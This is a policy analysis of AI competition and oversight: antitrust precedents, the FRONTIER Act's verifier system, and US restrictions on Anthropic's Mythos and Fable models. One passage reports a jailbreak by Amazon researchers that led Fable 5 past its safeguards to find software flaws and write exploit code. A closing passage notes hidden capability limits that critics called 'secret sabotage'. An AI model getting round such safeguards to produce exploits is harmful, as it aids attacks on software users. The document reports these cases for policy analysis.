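*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved the society's code, which covered devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. After Hydrolevel won a customer with a new design, he and the committee's chairman helped write a question to the society, and the chairman drafted the answer. The answer suggested that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to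 customers. The court held the society itself liable because these volunteers had acted with its apparent authority.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a fire-safety association whose electrical code many states and cities turned into law. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and wanted the code to approve it. Steel tubing producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed 394 to 390. The steel producers had followed the association's rules, and they argued that they had merely tried to influence legislation, which companies may do together even for selfish reasons. The court rejected this defense because they had a commercial interest and had used their votes in a private body.

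The three chief executives can therefore campaign together in Congress for an aviation-style agency. They would take a greater legal risk if their staff filled the committees of a private standards body and voted, without good evidence, that nobody could safely publish a model's weights. Mistral could sue them and perhaps the body too. An independent majority on the board would make such a vote less likely, but *Hydrolevel* shows that a single committee can harm a competitor.

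A broad antitrust waiver would weaken this protection for smaller labs. Felstead wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it to collude. Holland & Knight points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already gives companies that work together partial protection from antitrust liability. The Act guarantees that courts will judge certain joint projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages, but it does not make a harmful agreement legal.

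In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. He wants them to say when a court should weigh a pause under the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at a set threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

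### Gomez's reply

The day after Amodei's September essay, Cohere published a response by Gomez, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He does not dispute that AI needs guardrails. Cohere's systems run in banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure can hurt people far beyond the user. He also says that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving.

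He objects that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies would form "a cartel by any other name", defining safety for the whole world and deciding how fast the technology advances while asking governments to relax the competition rules that restrain them.

His argument is strongest when the proposals are considered together. If the leaders only agreed on safety tests, competitors could still challenge a test that unfairly excluded them, and if the leaders only slowed down, others could catch up. But companies that could set the tests, agree on the pace and avoid lawsuits over either would have a great deal of control over who could compete with them.

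Others made similar criticisms. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) alleges a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a restriction Anthropic accepts voluntarily gives it an advantage only if the state also imposes it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that burdensome rules would destroy new companies that can't afford to comply.

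One problem with calling the plan a cartel is that competitors outside a cartel usually gain from it. When companies agree to hold back output, their customers suffer, but outside competitors can sell more at a higher price. A slowdown among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should give Cohere time to catch up, and would hurt Cohere only if the limits also applied to it.

The proposed rules might hold back a smaller lab once it came close to the leaders. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants regulators to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A challenger would reach that threshold after the leaders had already sold products near it, and would have less money for safety research. Amodei's exemption helps labs while they are behind but does little to help them overtake the leaders.

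Gomez, like Amodei, has commercial interests here. Cohere competes with the three companies, and rules based on their priorities would reward work that Cohere's framework mostly leaves out.

### The comparison with credit ratings

Gomez's main historical example is the market for credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975, the SEC began using ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, and it recognised three agencies. Gomez writes that the SEC never published criteria for recognising others, that 25 years later there were still only three, and that these agencies then gave top grades to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis of 2008.

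His count is right for both dates but omits the changes between them. After accepting Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, the SEC recognised four more agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s. By 2000, mergers had eliminated all four as separate firms. Regulation was therefore only part of the reason the number stayed so low.

It was still a barrier, because the SEC's staff looked mainly at whether the market already widely accepted an agency's ratings, and new agencies struggled to gain that acceptance without the SEC's recognition. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced this informal process with registration under published conditions and set a deadline for the SEC's decision. About ten agencies are now registered. According to the SEC, the three largest still account for well over 90% of outstanding ratings, although smaller agencies have done better in some areas, such as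 asset-backed securities.

This supports Gomez's point that timing matters. If a government favours a few firms for decades, opening the market afterwards may change little, because investors have grown used to those firms. Hassabis's plan would avoid one of the SEC's mistakes if the standards body published its benchmarks from the start.

The comparison also fits less well because the leading AI developers correspond to the companies that issued bonds, while evaluators correspond to the rating agencies those companies paid to rate their bonds. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, use the history to warn about evaluators who depend on the developers they test, and it supports that warning well. However, it does not show large borrowers using ratings to keep small ones out of the market.

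Gomez's second example is closer to his complaint because, as in AI, the dominant producers themselves asked for an exception and cited safety. He writes that European car manufacturers lobbied for an exemption from competition law in 1985, arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that the makers had to control who sold and serviced them.

### Whether public oversight is the remedy

The leaders respond to such criticism by saying they are asking for an end to private rule-making. Altman writes that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026), and OpenAI's June plan says much the same. Hassabis wants federal supervision of the standards body he proposes, and Amodei wants the government to be able to overrule his own company.

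The proposals for a standards body deserve serious consideration because the leading developers now judge themselves. A public body could publish its drafts, hear objections and give reasons for its decisions. It could also reject what the leaders proposed, as European officials did when they kept outside testing in their code.

A government can supervise a standard without having much influence over its content. Khan argues that merely ratifying companies' proposals would fall short of a democratic process. She also warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. When an American agency changes binding rules, it normally has to invite comments and explain the change. OpenAI's plan does not describe such a process.

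The leading developers also have the resources to take part in many standards groups. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists at least seven that the company helped to found, helps to run or participates in. A lab of fifty people would struggle to follow that many, let alone send an engineer to each.

To deal with part of this, Nguyen and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but give no money to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The government also needs experts of its own, and it has had trouble keeping them. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

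Even a well-staffed American regulator would answer to American voters. Canadians do not elect the officials who supervise the SEC, yet the Canadian company Cohere would have to pass the new body's tests to sell a frontier model in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body that American industry pays for, and they propose reserving seats for allied governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* proposes including governments and civil society in the forum that the chief executives offered at Evian.

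## The FRONTIER Act and the supply of approved evaluators

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill would give private evaluators some of the work that the chief executives want a standards body to do. It would spare most small labs the expensive duties, but those labs may still want the same evaluators as the leading developers, and there may be too few for everyone.

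### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
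| AI development spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this tier | Report on each new model, reports of safety incidents | Published framework, yearly audit, registration and fee | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article, gives the same figures for the top tier. Because the revenue test also runs over 36 months, a company could meet it by averaging about $1.7 billion a year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier.

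Of the three invented labs, Alder would have no duties because it used only 5 × 10^25 operations. Birch and Cedar, with yearly revenue of $80 million and $600 million, both pass the revenue test for a large developer, so their tier depends on whether they have spent $1 billion. At the computing prices assumed earlier for Europe, a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs about $280 million. One such run would leave either lab in the lowest tier, though spending on salaries and further runs could move it to a higher one.

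Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone. The bill would leave Alder alone, but it would require Birch to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Birch would also face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, more than four times what it earns in a day. California's law has no such penalty for a lab of Birch's size.

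The bill requires less of a well-funded start-up with few sales. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but earned less than $50 million in three years would have to publish reports on its models but would not need a framework.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so officials could not use them to bring smaller labs under the law. More of these labs could still pass 10^26 operations if computing became cheaper.

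### What the verifiers would judge

A large developer's framework would cover much the same topics as under California's law, but the federal government would set minimum requirements for it. The developer would also have to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". Like the similar clause in California's law, this could lead other labs to adopt the leading developers' choices.

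Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. As in Illinois, a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an attack that kills thousands. The bill has no formula for this, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

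The verifier would work through the following steps:

1. It examines the company's records, systems and staff, including its use of models that it has not released.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and how to fix them.
3. The company has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
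4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier could not block a release itself, but the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

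Supporters like the bill's flexibility. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, welcomes its use of licensed verifiers instead of detailed technical standards, which would be hard to update. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that says it developed this model of verification, expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods. Competition could also lower prices for smaller labs.

### Where the bill stands

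The bill had not become law by 1 December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and a December floor vote.

Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take office in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

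The main change concerns state law. The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said this was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Under her new summary, dated 19 November, the bill would keep state laws that protect the public more strongly and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

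The July bill could free Cedar from California's requirement to have a framework if Cedar had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. Trahan's rewrite would let California keep that requirement.

### How a shortage could hold back exempt labs

Suppose the bill passes and the government licenses three verifiers, each able to complete four assessments a year, for a total of 12. Five very large developers, each needing a report every six months, would use 10 of those.

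Six smaller labs each want one assessment because a bank has asked for proof that their models are safe, though no law requires them to hire a verifier. Only two places are left each year, so the last two labs have to wait until the third year. They may have lost the bank's business long before then.

The smaller labs are also likely to be outbid. A very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, so it would pay a great deal for a place with one. Birch wants an assessment only to win a customer, so it would drop out once the assessment cost more than the customer was worth.

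Small changes in supply have a large effect in this example. A fourth verifier would add four places, enough for all six labs to finish in the first year. But the bill also lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments, for instance after a safety incident. Two such assessments would take both spare places. If the government revoked one verifier's licence, only eight places a year would remain, too few even for the very large developers.

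The bill's deadlines could put a growing lab at a disadvantage. Companies already in the top tier would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government first licensed one able to take on a client. A lab that entered the tier later would normally have 90 days, and by then its competitors might have booked the available verifiers years ahead. Only newcomers would face this disadvantage, so it would be a barrier to entry even in Stigler's narrow sense.

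A developer that newly qualifies as large would also have 90 days to hire an auditor, unless the law was still in its first year. Unlike Europe's code, the bill makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor, though a prosecutor might well decide not to seek a penalty.

The bill does not require a smaller lab to wait for an assessment before it releases a model. The shortage would therefore do most harm where customers insist on an assessment, and there is still little evidence that they do. Amuse on X compares the bill to a bridge inspection system with three qualified firms and a nine-month wait for each appointment. The warning about assessments is fair, but the comparison makes the bill look stricter than it is, because a developer could sell its model while it waited.

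### Who could do the work

The supply of evaluators appears small. METR and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models, but no organisation has a licence under the bill yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article with a co-author from Fathom, said that only "a few independent labs" were working on such measurements and that the science was far from ready. Fathom wants Congress to create a market for verifiers, so it has an interest in describing the need as urgent.

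The work also varies in difficulty. A compliance audit resembles other corporate audits, since the auditor compares what a company promised with what it did. The bill does not require a licence for this, and an accounting firm could qualify by hiring or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Judging whether a framework is adequate requires much deeper knowledge of how the models might fail, and probably fewer organisations can do it.

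The Act's sponsors tried to encourage more organisations to become verifiers. Verifiers could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, so a group that knew only about biological weapons could still take part. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organisations might be willing to do the work. But it would also mean that victims could not normally sue a verifier for carelessness.

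A verifier could still lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A nervous verifier might therefore recommend every precaution it could think of. The largest companies could afford to follow all of these recommendations, but a smaller lab that hired the same verifier might struggle to.

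Price may matter as much to a small lab as the number of verifiers. A continuing review of a company's records, staff and systems would probably cost much more than the basic tests in the European code. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers that keep others out, but would not specifically require it to report prices.

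The June draft would have created more demand for licensed verifiers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would have subjected frontier developers in general to audits by these verifiers, and that some in the industry called the system aggressive. The July version limited the audits to the top tier of developers, which left verifiers more time for other work.

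California lawmakers have considered similar ideas. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would have been voluntary, but a lab that could not get an appointment with a certifier would have lacked a legal defence that its certified competitors had. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register might help a small lab find an auditor and avoid a bad one, but it would not itself increase the supply of auditors.

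In September 2026, as part of Amodei's plan for slowing development, Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see problems during development that a tester with a finished model would miss. But an expert who spends the year inside Anthropic is unavailable to test Birch's model, so unless more people enter the field, hosting them could worsen the shortage for everyone else. If customers came to expect this degree of openness, a lab of fifty people would also need the time and security staff to host outsiders.

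### Independence and the dispute over METR

Critics say METR, one of the best-known evaluators, is too close to Anthropic's funders and staff. Such ties could give METR a reason to soften a finding, though they would not show that it had. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

The bill directly addresses the simplest conflicts of interest. As in Illinois, it would bar a large developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it would bar fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

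These rules might not cover the ties that METR's critics describe. For example, a donor to a nonprofit evaluator might also own shares in a developer. The developer and the evaluator would have no stake in each other, but the donor could lose money if the evaluator published a damaging report. A ban on financial interests also wouldn't cover friendships or former jobs.

Licensed verifiers would face broader rules. They would have to report their sources of funding, check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest, and show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole. But the bill lets the Under Secretary decide what counts as a conflict, so the rules could be strict or lax.

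METR also has a possible conflict of interest unrelated to its donors. If it became a verifier, it might have to judge a framework based on one of its own templates, much as SaferAI graded the framework it had helped G42 write.

Very strict independence rules would reduce the supply of verifiers, because many people who can test advanced models have probably worked for a company that builds them or with its staff. In the hypothetical market, disqualifying one of the three verifiers would leave too few places for the largest developers and none for anyone else. The Under Secretary could keep more verifiers by barring each one only from assessing companies it has ties to. A verifier close to Anthropic could then assess Google, but the bill may not allow this because it requires verifiers to be independent of the whole industry.

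### Direct review by the government

Some members of Congress would rather have the government do the testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants a mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said outside audits are not enough, according to Amuse on X. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that every developer above a computing threshold would have to submit its models before selling them.

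Testing by a public agency could cost a small lab less. If taxpayers paid for the tests, Birch would need staff to prepare the model and answer questions but would not have to outbid Google for an evaluator. If the agency charged the full cost of each test, Birch would lose much of that advantage.

If an agency had to test each model before it could go on sale, delay would be a greater danger than under the FRONTIER Act. If the agency could test 12 models a year and developers submitted 16, four would have to wait. A large company could keep selling its older models in the meantime, but a start-up waiting for approval of its first model might have nothing to sell. The agency could reduce this harm by testing a newcomer's first model before a large company's fifth. Private verifiers would have little financial reason to do the same.

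Private verifiers would be under commercial pressure from a very small group of clients. A verifier with two very large developers as clients might lose half its income if either left. The bill would stop a company from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, but the company could still look for a more lenient auditor the next year. Critics found the same weakness in the credit rating agencies. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators to developers would help, but the July bill leaves the choice to the companies.

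A government agency would not lose income by failing a model. But a president who wanted to help or punish a particular company could still pressure the agency, and it might rely on the leading developers for information and staff.

Amuse on X cites Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI would probably be in the top tier, so the bill's heaviest duties would fall on it and a few companies of similar size. Its support therefore does not fit a simple attempt to raise smaller rivals' costs. OpenAI may prefer to be checked by a private verifier that cannot block a release rather than by an agency that can.

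On this point, smaller labs' interests are close to OpenAI's. These labs could tolerate a shortage of private verifiers as long as they could sell their models without an assessment. But if Congress let regulators block a release based on a verifier's findings, as Amodei proposes, and applied the rule to smaller labs too, waiting for a private verifier could keep a newcomer off the market as effectively as waiting for a public one.

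## Restricted access to the strongest models

Companies made some of the decisions to restrict access to the strongest models and the US government made others, though people often confuse them. Anthropic kept one model from the public in April, and OpenAI limited two of its own later in the year. The US Secretary of Commerce used export controls to bar foreigners from two later Anthropic models. Weeks after that, sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary suspend a dangerous model.

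| Date in 2026 | Model | Who decided | Who could then use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 chosen organisations, expanding to about 200 from June |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anyone could use Fable 5, but only chosen organisations could use Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic then cut off all users | Nobody, according to Anthropic |
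| 26 June | Mythos 5 | The US government | More than 100 American organisations |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of vetted partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The US government, which had lifted its order the day before | Anyone |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, under its own framework | Paying users, without the most advanced cyber abilities |

### Anthropic's decision in April

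Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In its system card, the safety report published with a model, Anthropic says this jump in ability led it to keep the model from general release. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, all American, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would give up to $100 million in usage credits.

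Anthropic said this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements. An outsider who knew every threshold in that policy could not have predicted from it that Anthropic would withhold the model, or who would get access to it.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations from fields such as power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

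A week later Anthropic released two versions of its next model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. It consulted the US government about who should get Mythos 5, but decided on its own to split the model into two versions.

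### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

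The order seems to have started with Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in discussions with US officials before the order, according to an anonymous source in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that weaker models already on sale could do the same.

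The government's reasons are in some doubt. Three days later, Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that officials had not published the letter. He also mentioned a report that officials were worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos, but that report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. Under these rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. But *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says it is still unsettled how far this applies to a model that stays on American servers and only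 answers questions.

The letter named only the two new models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos therefore kept the older Mythos Preview. Even within the US government, some of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

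### The approved list and GPT-5.6

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Under the terms Reddie quotes, organisations on an attached list no longer needed an export licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. For example, an Indian engineer at a listed American bank could use the model without a licence, but a British bank still needed one.

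Anthropic had chosen its own users until then. The government now approved the list, though many of the organisations on it already belonged to Glasswing, according to a source quoted by The Indian Express. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, complained that nobody knew how the companies had been picked.

The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared the partners' details with the authorities. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month that let developers voluntarily offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The government had not ordered the delay, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because the government had forced Anthropic's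 models off the market two weeks earlier. Altman supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

OpenAI's framework played a much clearer part in the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full abilities. Outsiders could read in the framework that a model at this level would need stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still chose the testers.

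### How Anthropic got its models back

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

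DW reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the American government early access to its strongest models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. None of these promises gave an allied government any say in a future cut-off.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have begun work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure:

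- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find the technique.

An agreed scale for scoring jailbreaks could stop a government from shutting down a model over a minor flaw. But large American companies are writing the first draft. Anthropic hopes the draft will help form the basis of rules for the whole industry, and has invited other developers to join. A lab that joined only after the scale became law would have to follow a standard it had not helped write. The scale's first criterion would help many smaller labs, because a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do what it makes possible.

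### What other governments asked for

The first users of Mythos were mostly American, but heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute was also allowed to test it. The European Central Bank, euro-area finance ministers and several EU countries also demanded access. The Next Web (2026) explains that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings.

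In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that within days Anthropic decided to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing, making it the first EU body to join. The terms were still unsettled. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides needed a framework for secure access, and heise online reported that they were discussing how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model.

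The US order interrupted those talks. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA among the organisations that lost access. However, an ENISA official had said in early June that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA therefore probably lost a promised tool rather than one it was using. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

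ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's offer, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said the British institute did not get 5.1 either. The US order was in force for only 18 days of ENISA's wait. For much of the rest, the two sides were negotiating terms, and Anthropic was coordinating with the American government over which foreign partners to admit. Europeans could not easily tell whether Anthropic or the American government was holding them up.

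Some American agencies also had to wait. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the main US cyberdefence agency did not have full access until June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that officials at several agencies complained that the White House had not told them how to get or use the model.

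In Europe, the order strengthened calls for AI that no foreign government could switch off. Nolan (2026) reported these reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Former British security minister Tom Tugendhat criticised his country for putting safety rules ahead of competitive AI.

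Nine days before the order, the European Commission had called for less dependence on foreign technology and proposed laws to support European chips, cloud services and AI, including a plan to triple data centre capacity over five to seven years. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are also planning a European system for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Europe would still need developers to supply the models and the American government to allow it.

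### Whether the delay left anyone exposed

Many of the American partners' repairs protected other countries too. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lyon can install the same update as one in Ohio. Anthropic chose partners partly for this reach. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

But European agencies also found flaws themselves once they had strong models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives several examples. ENISA used the company's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions. Poland's cyber response team found six in the operating system for MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks that the team had already seen. In a review of 27 software projects, the maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and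 confirmed 95% of them.

Of these examples, the MikroTik attacks come closest to evidence of harm, because attackers exploited the flaws before fixes were ready. But they do not show that Mythos would have found those flaws sooner if the Poles had had access in April. OpenAI also has an interest in showing how useful its models are to governments.

ENISA's late start matters much more if attackers get models like Mythos quickly. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. If it took six months, the first partners would have had nearly eight months to prepare and ENISA about three. If it took twelve, the first partners would have had nearly fourteen months and ENISA about nine.

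Early fears about Mythos helping attackers also appeared overstated by June, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026). Early access has drawbacks too. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. In November, Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency told members of Congress that rushed repairs of flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems, according to a news report cited in ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026).

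### Small security firms and smaller labs

A security firm outside Glasswing could lose business to one inside it. Suppose two firms bid to test a hospital's software. One can use Mythos 5, while the other has only Fable 5, which routes cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. The hospital would have good reason to choose the first firm even if their staff were equally skilled.

Access has since become wider and cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. At the published prices, a search that reads a billion tokens of code and writes 100 million would have cost $37,500 with Mythos Preview and would cost $12,000 with Mythos 5.2. Firms that got access later pay lower prices, but the first partners received credits from Anthropic and had access months earlier.

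Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a product that searches customers' code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2. A small company can get some of the model's benefits by buying it. But a security firm that wants to use Mythos directly has to apply to Anthropic, which is also its competitor. Anthropic therefore has a conflict of interest, even if it treats every applicant fairly.

Smaller AI developers that had built products on Fable 5 had to switch models without warning in June. They also face safeguards that pass suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is worried about competitors in authoritarian countries, but a lab elsewhere might trigger the same safeguard with legitimate large-scale testing. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company withdrew some hidden limits after researchers and developers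 accused it of "secret sabotage". A lab can't plan around a limit it doesn't know about, and might mistake the effects for a fault in its own work.

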